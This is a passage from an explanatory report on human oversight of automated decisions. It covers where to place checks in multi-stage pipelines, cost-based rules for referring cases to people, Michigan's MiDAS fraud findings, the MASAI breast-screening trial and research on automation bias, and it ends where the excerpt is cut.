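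A later stage can hide an earlier fault. In one case, the operator asked for everything except scissors to take priority, but the system recorded the rule as "first come, first served". The simulation ran for about two minutes and reported no departures from the priority rule, because it was comparing the robots' behaviour with the wrong rule. The system eventually rejected the plan, but only for being too slow. A person comparing the request with the recorded rule would have seen the problem in a few seconds.

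All four cases that reached the final human review passed it. This is weak evidence for a check at the end, because the reviewers were the researchers, two of the cases shared the same simulation run, and the mistranslated rule never reached the review.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *pAI-Econ-claude*, reached similar principles while building a system that helps economists write theory. A finished proof with a hidden assumption looks like any other proof, so they check for gaps while the reasoning is still in separate steps. The only modelling choice with a compulsory stop is the researcher's choice of equilibrium concept (the definition of a stable outcome), because a mistake there invalidates every later result. Two evaluators who didn't know which system had produced each paper preferred this system's papers to those of an unchecked system on four of five tasks. The comparison tested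 all the checks together, so it can't show how much their placement contributed.

### Checks that help trace a fault

Suppose the lender's defaults rise and nobody knows which stage is responsible. Emadi studied where to place checks to locate faults like this one, which is a different goal from catching them before they do harm.

Later stages blur the evidence about earlier steps. In Emadi's model, each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If η is 0.9, at most 59% of the difference survives five stages and at most 23% survives fourteen. A check restores the evidence because investigators can compare a step with the next check instead of with the final outcome.

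Emadi compared four ways of placing three checks in an artificial process of 20 steps:

| Placement | Checks after steps | Longest run without a check | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 10, 15 | 5 steps | 0.41 |
| Random | 2, 13, 14 | 11 steps | 0.69 |
| Early | 2, 4, 6 | 14 steps | 0.77 |
| Late | 14, 16, 18 | 14 steps | 0.77 |

Spacing the checks evenly lowered the worst-case error by 40% to 47%. These figures all equal 1 − 0.9ᴸ, where L is the longest run of stages without a check, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it on a real process.

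Even spacing is best only if every stage blurs the evidence equally. In another of Emadi's examples, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts blur the evidence much more than the later ones, so the best place for a single check is after contact 16 rather than halfway through.

With five stages, the lender has little to gain from careful spacing. Emadi's example of a 50-stage chip factory suggests that results from 10,000 wafers could reveal faults up to about 48 stages back. This finding matters more for agents that take dozens of steps. Tracing faults also needs only a sample. Staff could re-examine 200 old files stage by stage to find out why defaults rose. Preventing a wrongful refusal, however, requires someone to check that application in time.

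### Michigan's unemployment system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. In many cases, no staff member reviewed the finding. The penalties could be 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017), so someone accused of fraudulently taking $1,000 could owe another $4,000.

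The best-known error rate is 93%, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It covers only the first batch of about 22,000 cases that the agency re-examined, all of which the computer had decided alone. The final review, which Michigan Public (2017) reported in August 2017, gives a lower figure for a larger group. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from a small-business association, adds the figure for cases that also went to an investigator:

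| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The reversal rate was about half as high where staff took part. Their involvement may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and the computer may have settled a different kind of case alone. A reversal also doesn't mean the person was owed all the money. The reviewers asked first whether the agency had overpaid someone and then whether that person had intended fraud, so an honest mistake could still leave a debt.

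Even so, a 44% reversal rate is terrible for a process with a person in it, and much of the reason is the stage at which that person was involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reported 6,872 reversals in May 2017, partway through the agency's review of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the claimant's quarterly wages.

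Averaging wages can make an honest claimant look dishonest. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings after that. The wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so the system flags undeclared income in every week of unemployment. An investigator who starts from the averaged figure sees the same false discrepancy. A person who asked the employer for the dates of work before the system compared the records would have prevented the error.

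The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a later state law requires human verification. This puts a person before the step that causes the harm, which the factory rules support, but that person still needs to check what the wage figure is based on. By August 2017, up to four years after the first findings, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

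### Where the lender should put its checks

For the imaginary lender, the two best places are straight after stage one and just before a decision takes effect.

| Possible check | Errors it can catch | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| After the model reads the documents | Misread figures | Very: every later stage uses them, and the debt-to-income ratio hides the mistake |
| After the rules | Rules applied wrongly | Hardly at all: the rule engine applies them reliably, so staff should test the table once instead of checking each case |
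| After the scorecard | Facts the score leaves out | Limited: staff learn more by comparing scores with repayments over many loans |
| Before a letter or payment goes out | Errors from any stage | Very: it is the last chance to prevent harm |

An early check finds more errors per hour, but a late check finds more in total. Assume again that every stage is 97% accurate, and that either check finds 80% of the errors in front of it. Checking the income figure in all 10,000 applications for two minutes each takes 333 hours and finds 240 errors. Reviewing every whole file for 20 minutes takes 3,333 hours and finds errors in about 938 files, which is nearly four times as many for ten times the hours. In practice the late reviewer may find fewer than 80%, because a finished file with a neat recommendation gives little reason to reopen the payslip.

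How far the late check should extend depends on cost. At $50 an hour, a 20-minute review costs about $17. If an uncaught error costs $800, the review is worth its cost only when the file's chance of containing one is above 2.6%. When each stage is 97% accurate, every file is above that threshold, which mainly suggests that the lender should improve its stages. If each stage were 99.5% accurate, no group of files would be above it, and the lender should keep the late review for decisions where an error costs much more than $800. It could also limit the early check to income figures where a plausible misreading would change the result.

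A lender that wanted only to save time would instead follow the model from Zhou and colleagues and check once, at the end. Its software can rerun a stage in seconds, so finding an error late wastes almost no time. Under the model's assumption that someone can always redo the work, a wrongful refusal counts only as a short delay. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit, and suggest counting money and risk as well as time when work has to be redone. They also suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

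"The end" also comes at a different time for each applicant. For the 1,000 people whom the rules decline, it comes right after stage two, so a check by the underwriters can't help them. If misread incomes are spread evenly across applicants, underwriters see only 60 of the 300. The other 240 need a check before the rules run or before the letter goes out.

The lender can also make the last stage easier to reverse by sending a provisional refusal that states the income figure it used and gives the applicant two weeks to correct it. The applicant knows the right figure, and asking costs the lender nothing. But many people won't reply, even when the stakes are high. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, although most of the findings that nobody appealed turned out to be wrong.

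## Which cases should be sent to a person?

Once an organisation has chosen the stage at which a person will check cases, it still has to choose which cases to send. The imaginary lender refers the 2,000 applicants with middling scores, because its scorecard separates good and bad risks least clearly among them. That is a reasonable start, but a middling score doesn't show what a mistake would cost or whether an underwriter would decide any better than the scorecard.

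### The referral rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the cost-based model of the "reject option". Here, rejecting a case means that the software declines to answer, so a "rejected" loan application goes to a person. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is that the software should decline when the expected loss from its own answer is at least the cost of declining.

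If a reviewer then decides the case, the cost of declining includes both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes. Let p be the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, q the chance that the decision is wrong after review, L the loss from a wrong decision, and r the cost of a review. On average an automatic decision costs p × L and a referral costs r + q × L, so the lender should refer a case when

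(p − q) × L > r

Suppose a wrong decision costs $4,000, including the harm to the applicant, a review costs $60, and underwriters get 2% of these cases wrong. The threshold is

p = q + r / L = 0.02 + 60 / 4,000 = 0.035

If the software has a 3% chance of being wrong, an automatic decision costs $120 on average and a referral costs $140, so the software should decide. At 5%, the automatic decision costs $200 on average, so the case should go to an underwriter.

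The lender has to measure q because underwriters also overturn decisions that were right. The inspection formula in the previous section assumes that a checker finds a fixed share of errors and adds none. Under that assumption, if underwriters found 80% of errors, q would be 0.2p and the threshold would fall to 1.9%.

For a yes-or-no decision, Chow's rule refers cases where the probability of "yes" falls in a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a referral that costs 0.2 on a scale where a mistake costs 1. The software answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. On the same scale, the lender's $140 referral costs 0.035, so the band runs from 3.5% to 96.5%. Even a band this wide may contain few applicants if the software's probabilities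 are usually close to 0% or 100%. Once a referral costs more than 0.5, the software should never refer a case, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that it isn't appropriate when software only estimates its confidence from data, as it nearly always does in practice. They prefer thresholds based on measured error rates. This matters even more for generative models, whose stated confidence can be badly calibrated around a cut-off.

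Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. An ambiguous applicant resembles both people who repaid and people who defaulted. A novel applicant, such as the first one to be paid entirely in a foreign currency, resembles nobody in the training data. The software may make a wrong prediction with high confidence for a novel applicant, so a confidence threshold can miss these cases. The lender therefore needs a separate filter that compares each file with past files before the scorecard runs.

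### Stakes and reversibility

The loss L varies far more between cases than the cost of a review does. With the same $60 review and 2% reviewer error rate, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a mistake | Refer when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $400 | 17% |
| $4,000 | 3.5% |
| $40,000 | 2.15% |

The threshold never falls below 2%, the underwriters' own error rate, because sending a case to someone who is no better at it than the software doesn't improve accuracy, however high the stakes.

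Mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals need separate thresholds, which depend on whose losses the lender counts. If it counts only its own, a default costs $9,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $300 in lost profit. The thresholds are then 2.7% for approvals and 22% for refusals, so hardly any refusals would reach an underwriter. If the lender also counts the applicant's losses, and a wrongful refusal costs $4,000 in all, the threshold for refusals returns to 3.5%.

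The ability to reverse mistakes lowers L only to the extent that people use it. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $4,000 if it stands and $200 if the applicant gets it corrected within two weeks. If half of these applicants get a correction, the average loss is $2,100 and the threshold rises to 4.9%. If only 7% do, about the share of Michigan's fraud cases that appeals resolved, the average loss is $3,734 and the threshold is 3.6%. A right of appeal is therefore a poor reason to review fewer refusals if few people use it.

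### Learning to defer

So far q has been the same for every case, but underwriters judge some cases better than others. The table applies the rule to four hypothetical groups of applicants, again with a $4,000 loss and a $60 review.

| Applicants | Software wrong | Underwriter wrong | Loss avoided by review | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing salaried job | 1% | 1% | $0 | No |
| New job | 6% | 1% | $200 | Yes |
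| Self-employed | 12% | 5% | $280 | Yes |
| No credit history | 20% | 22% | −$80 | No |

The software is least reliable on applicants with no credit history, so a rule based only on its uncertainty would refer them to underwriters first. But underwriters are even less reliable on these applicants, and each review would waste $60. The lender should instead look for better evidence, such as rent payments.

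*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, a way to train software to make this comparison. In its example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is worse at recognising them. If the doctor knows some other disease well, the model should send the doctor more of those cases than it would based on its own uncertainty alone.

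The training minimises the loss of the whole system:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + cost of referral)]

Here s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. The software trains on both the right answer and the person's answer, so it can learn which kinds of case the person handles better. Madras and colleagues proved that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person's loss is the same every time. If underwriters are biased against a group, it may be fairer to send them fewer of that group's files, even when the software is unsure.

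Madras and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used real doctors' gradings of diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. They ranked the photographs by how much the doctors' expected error exceeded the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the algorithm alone and 3.5% for the combination.

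There were two reasons for the gain. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and its mistakes were concentrated in a small group that doctors could take over. Automating the easy photographs also let more doctors grade each hard one. Raghu and colleagues used existing gradings, so they didn't test whether doctors would perform as well on a working day made up entirely of hard cases.

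A lender that wants to copy this needs underwriters' decisions on all kinds of applications, including those its software normally settles. It also needs to know which decisions were right, and it has to collect this data again as staff change.

### When reviewers are scarce

The $60 cost of a review covers the underwriter's time but not the value of any other review it displaces. If the underwriters are fully booked and each extra referral displaces a review worth $40 after its own costs, the referral's total cost is $100, and the threshold rises from 3.5% to 0.02 + 100 / 4,000 = 4.5%.

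Reviews also differ in length. A ten-minute review that avoids $100 of losses is a better use of a busy underwriter's time than an hour-long one that avoids $300. The lender should rank waiting files by the loss avoided per minute, except for those about to miss a deadline.

Some organisations refer a fixed share of cases, starting with those where the software is least confident. This keeps the workload steady. However, in a month with many doubtful applications, the software decides some that it would have referred in a month with fewer.

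Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, which has one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from referral to decision is

1 / (files the reviewer can handle per day − files that arrive per day)

If an underwriter can handle ten files a day and receives eight, applicants wait half a day on average. The average wait is one day at nine files and two days at 9.5. If a model's unnecessary referrals add 24% to the work, as in the earlier example, eight files become 9.92 and the average wait grows to 12.5 days. Most of the people waiting would be applicants who did need an underwriter.

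### Why more experts can mean more or fewer hours of review

In November 2026, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, published a model of AI agents that share a few human experts. Each agent works through several stages, and the system saves the work after each stage. An automatic test can show that something has gone wrong without showing where. The controlling software then makes up to three decisions:

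1. It asks an expert for a diagnosis, lets the agent attempt a repair without one, or gives up.
2. When an expert becomes free, it chooses which waiting request to serve.
3. When the diagnosis arrives, it chooses how much of the saved work to keep and how to redo the rest.

The aim is to complete as much valuable work on time as possible, after subtracting the costs of experts, waiting and repeated work.

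In one example, a faulty job arrives at the start and another arrives later. With one expert, the first job is diagnosed immediately, because the expert will be busy with the second by the time an unaided repair could fail. If each diagnosis takes an hour, the two jobs use two hours of expert time. With two experts, the first job needs a diagnosis only if an unaided repair fails, which happens half the time, so the expected expert time falls to 1.5 hours.

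In another example, three jobs arrive at the start and two arrive later. With only one expert, demand is so high that one of the early jobs gets a repair attempt first. With a second expert, it becomes worthwhile to diagnose that job immediately, and the total rises from three hours to five. Net value increases in both examples, before subtracting the cost of employing the extra expert.

The second pattern appeared in larger simulations by Zhou, Zhang and Peng. When they increased the number of experts from one to three, the average expert time per job roughly doubled, as did the share of jobs in which a diagnosis was requested before a repair was tried. A lender therefore can't predict a new underwriter's workload from last year's referrals, because last year's staffing affected how many cases it referred.

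In the busiest simulation, where one diagnosis per job would have taken 125% of the experts' time, only 37% of jobs finished on time when every job was sent to an expert. That compares with 89% when the software chose which jobs to refer and 88% with no experts at all. Selective referral therefore added little to on-time completion, but it saved enough repeated work to raise net value by 8.7% over full automation. That advantage depended on knowing how accurate the experts were. When the software was set to assume that diagnoses were right 78% of the time and the true figure was 55%, the results were worse than with full automation.

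The final test used 177 real software defects from 11 code repositories. Compared with fully automatic repair, selective diagnosis raised timely completion by 3.27 percentage points and net value by 1.85%. The gain in net value is uncertain across repositories, since its 95% interval runs from a clear loss to about three times the average gain. The repair results were real, but the queue was simulated, and a model that had the correct repairs wrote the "expert" reports. The test supports selecting which cases get help, but it provides little evidence about how human experts would perform.

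### Reviews that also teach

A review can improve later decisions as well as the current one. If the lender values what it learns from each review at $20, the net cost of a review falls from $60 to $40 and the threshold falls from 3.5% to 3%.

Heydari (2026) modelled this effect in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. In the model, four cases arrive in each period, and a case succeeds only if all three of its stages are right. The AI initially gets each stage wrong 40% of the time, so only 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases succeed without review. Each stage has a specialist who can initially correct 40% of the AI's errors, but there is time to review only one stage of one case per period.

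A review can have three benefits. It may correct the current case, it has a 25% chance of making the specialist more skilled, and a successful correction has an 80% chance of making the AI at that stage more accurate. Heydari calculated the expected number of successful cases over 30 periods, after review costs and with later successes counting slightly less:

| How the organisation assigns reviews | Successful cases |
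|---|---|
| A random stage each time | 26.30 |
| A fixed rotation | 26.60 |
| The best schedule set in advance | 26.62 |
| The best choice given what people and AI have learned so far | 29.15 |

Choosing which stage to review based on what had been learned so far was 10.85% better than choosing at random and 9.5% better than the best schedule set in advance. A simple rule that picks the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaks ties in favour of the more skilled specialist, achieved almost all of this gain. Reviews stop once the AI at every stage is as accurate as it can get.

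The organisation in this model always knows exactly how accurate its people and AI are, and nobody forgets anything. The gain from adapting also depends on the AI learning from corrections. When Heydari removed that learning, adapting was worth less than a thousandth of a case. A lender whose underwriters correct an AI's errors, but never use the corrections to improve the AI or its instructions, should expect almost no gain from adapting.

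### A field trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested score-based routing. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a system in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the X-rays.

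The score ran from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. No woman got a result from the AI alone. Missing a cancer is so harmful that the trial used the score only to decide whether a second reader was worthwhile. The radiologists also made the final decision. They were told to call back women in the very highest risk group unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

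*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are the main evidence of what screening missed.

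| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

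Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of showing that the new system was not worse by more than a set margin of 20%.

These results are strong evidence for the intervention as a whole, but they don't show how much the routing contributed. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, which may account for many of the extra cancers. Radiologists could also see the scores, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more alert on high-risk examinations and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

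### Sampling the cases that nobody referred

Researchers could count missed cancers in MASAI because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually and a registry records the diagnosis, but a wrongly refused loan leaves no such record. If underwriters see only the files that the software marks as uncertain, the lender will never learn of the mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

Those mistakes can be common. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of the same AI product, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers would have been invisible at screening, so no version could be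 expected to catch them all. But testing the new version only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have overstated the improvement.

The lender can address this by reviewing a random sample of the 8,000 cases that the software settled alone. Suppose underwriters re-examine 300 of them and find 12 wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 4%, or about 320 applications, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.3% to 6.9%. This estimate is above the 3.5% threshold, so the software has probably been deciding cases that it should have referred. The 12 files may also show which ones. If eight of them involve self-employed applicants, the lender can start by referring more of that group.

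The lender can sample more heavily where mistakes do more harm, as long as it adjusts the totals. If it reviews 10% of automatic refusals and 2% of automatic approvals, it should count each mistaken refusal it finds as 10 and each mistaken approval as 50. The sample also provides underwriters' decisions on cases they wouldn't normally see, which learning to defer requires.

Staff shouldn't choose which files to sample, because they would tend to pick those that look odd, and the software may have referred most of those already. The lender should also mix the sampled files, unmarked, with ordinary referrals, since an underwriter who knows that the software was confident may look less carefully.

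## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

The lender's rule for referrals assumed that underwriters get 2% of cases wrong. If they accept whatever the software recommends, they make the same mistakes as the software, and the $60 spent on each review is wasted. A review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the error and can do something about it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

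Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when an underwriter approves a bad loan because the model recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the machine didn't flag it.

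People pay less attention when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of loan files behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the model improves. The lender would still gain from the better model. At these miss rates, cutting the model's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the share of files with an uncaught error from 3.5% to 0.3%.

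Reviewers may also have too little time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. Time pressure can also make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers judged each estimate by whether it fell above or below a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and used good advice to correct their own mistake 29 times. The 7% understates how often they gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Under time pressure the 7% hardly changed, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

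Earlier stages can also frame the case before the reviewer opens it, as when Michigan's investigators started from averaged wages. *First Impressions* (2026) measured a similar effect with product reviews. People followed an AI summary more closely when they read it before the reviews than when they read it afterwards, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. An underwriter who sees the score before the file is like someone who reads the summary first.

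### Noticing an error without acting on it

Some reviewers see the mistake but don't correct it. Suppose the lender's underwriters can accept a recommendation with one click, but an override requires a written explanation and a manager's signature. An underwriter with a daily target then has a good reason not to override a doubtful refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes authority a condition of real oversight, which means overriding the system must not hurt a reviewer's career when managers measure throughput.

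Employees may also hold back objections out of loyalty to their employer. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 of the human resources and banking professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

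A reviewer who can correct one case may still be unable to stop a faulty model. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sumeet Chabria advises banks to rehearse who has the authority to stop a model, what should trigger a stop and what the fallback is.

The lender can measure the two failures separately. Suppose it plants 100 wrong recommendations among its underwriters' files and asks the underwriters to record a private opinion before each official decision. They mark 60 of the 100 as wrong but override only 35. Better evidence or training might help with the 40 errors they didn't notice. For the 25 they noticed and let through, the lender needs to change its targets, its paperwork or the underwriters' authority.

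### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the older evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

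| Experiments | Effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

People with AI advice outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they lost some of the AI's accuracy by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

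In two of the tasks, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help the lender least in the cases where the software is already better than they are.

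Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. But results varied greatly between experiments, and nearly all of this research was done before people used generative models as everyday advisers.

### When the machine gives fluent reasons

A generative model can give an underwriter paragraphs of persuasive text along with the number a scorecard would provide. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that models can present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, which makes errors hard to detect.

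*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected scores only on the cases that contained them, the average score on those cases was about 62%.

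The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests it is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their chance of deciding correctly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the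 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Fluent reasons can also help people to find errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with an AI's answer and different kinds of support:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
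|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations did considerably better than the AI alone. They still missed more than half of its errors. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a careful reader can check each reason against the text. An underwriter can do the same with a loan file only if it contains the necessary documents and there is time to read them.

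*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on realistic tasks, while five of the other nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome. Laboratory figures therefore probably exaggerate how often attentive professionals follow bad advice. However, the physicians in Pakistan, who were also professionals, did much worse when the advice was wrong.

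### Hiring and lending

Reviewers can adopt an AI's biases as well as its mistakes. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. People's choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. The bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

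Gaudeul and colleagues found a different problem among 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

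The professionals followed the generic and fair AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more from the experiment by always following either AI. Rejecting much of this useful advice didn't filter out the discrimination. The generic AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians, and people with the fair AI continued to favour applicants of the nationality they preferred.

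Gaudeul and colleagues used simple statistical models and brief applicant profiles, so a written argument from a current generative model might have influenced people more. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer who often disagrees with the machine isn't necessarily correcting its errors.

### Does it help to judge first?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer should reduce its influence. *Trusting the Tool* and *Is That Clear?* (2026) both cite experiments in which such measures reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less.

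*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of AI and clinician diagnosis with 70 clinicians. One group saw a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group worked through each case with ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and criticise each.

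| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 75% | Not compared |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |

Clinicians who judged first were no more accurate and took about a minute longer per case, though the differences in accuracy and time could both be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

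The AI in this trial scored 87% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects people mainly when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors to test that. After seeing the AI's answer, clinicians who had judged first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

The clinicians who judged first also influenced the AI, because they pasted their answers into it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it wasn't. The AI had been instructed to ignore the clinician's view. A second opinion like this can reassure a reviewer without adding much independent evidence.

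The design of the collaboration seems to matter more than the order. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a standard language model and 74% without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and found a much larger benefit from an AI that compared its reasoning with the clinician's.

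Independent opinions are useful because people and machines make different mistakes. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which covers more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone.

Suppose an underwriter and a model each get 5% of 2,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 190 applications and are both wrong on only five. If the underwriter always follows the model, 100 decisions are wrong and there are no disagreements to investigate. Real errors overlap more, since both may rely on the same misread income. Even so, the lender should have underwriters record a provisional decision before seeing the model's, keep that decision from the model, and review the application again when the two disagree. An extra minute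 on each of the 2,000 applications adds about 33 hours.

### Cigna's bulk denials

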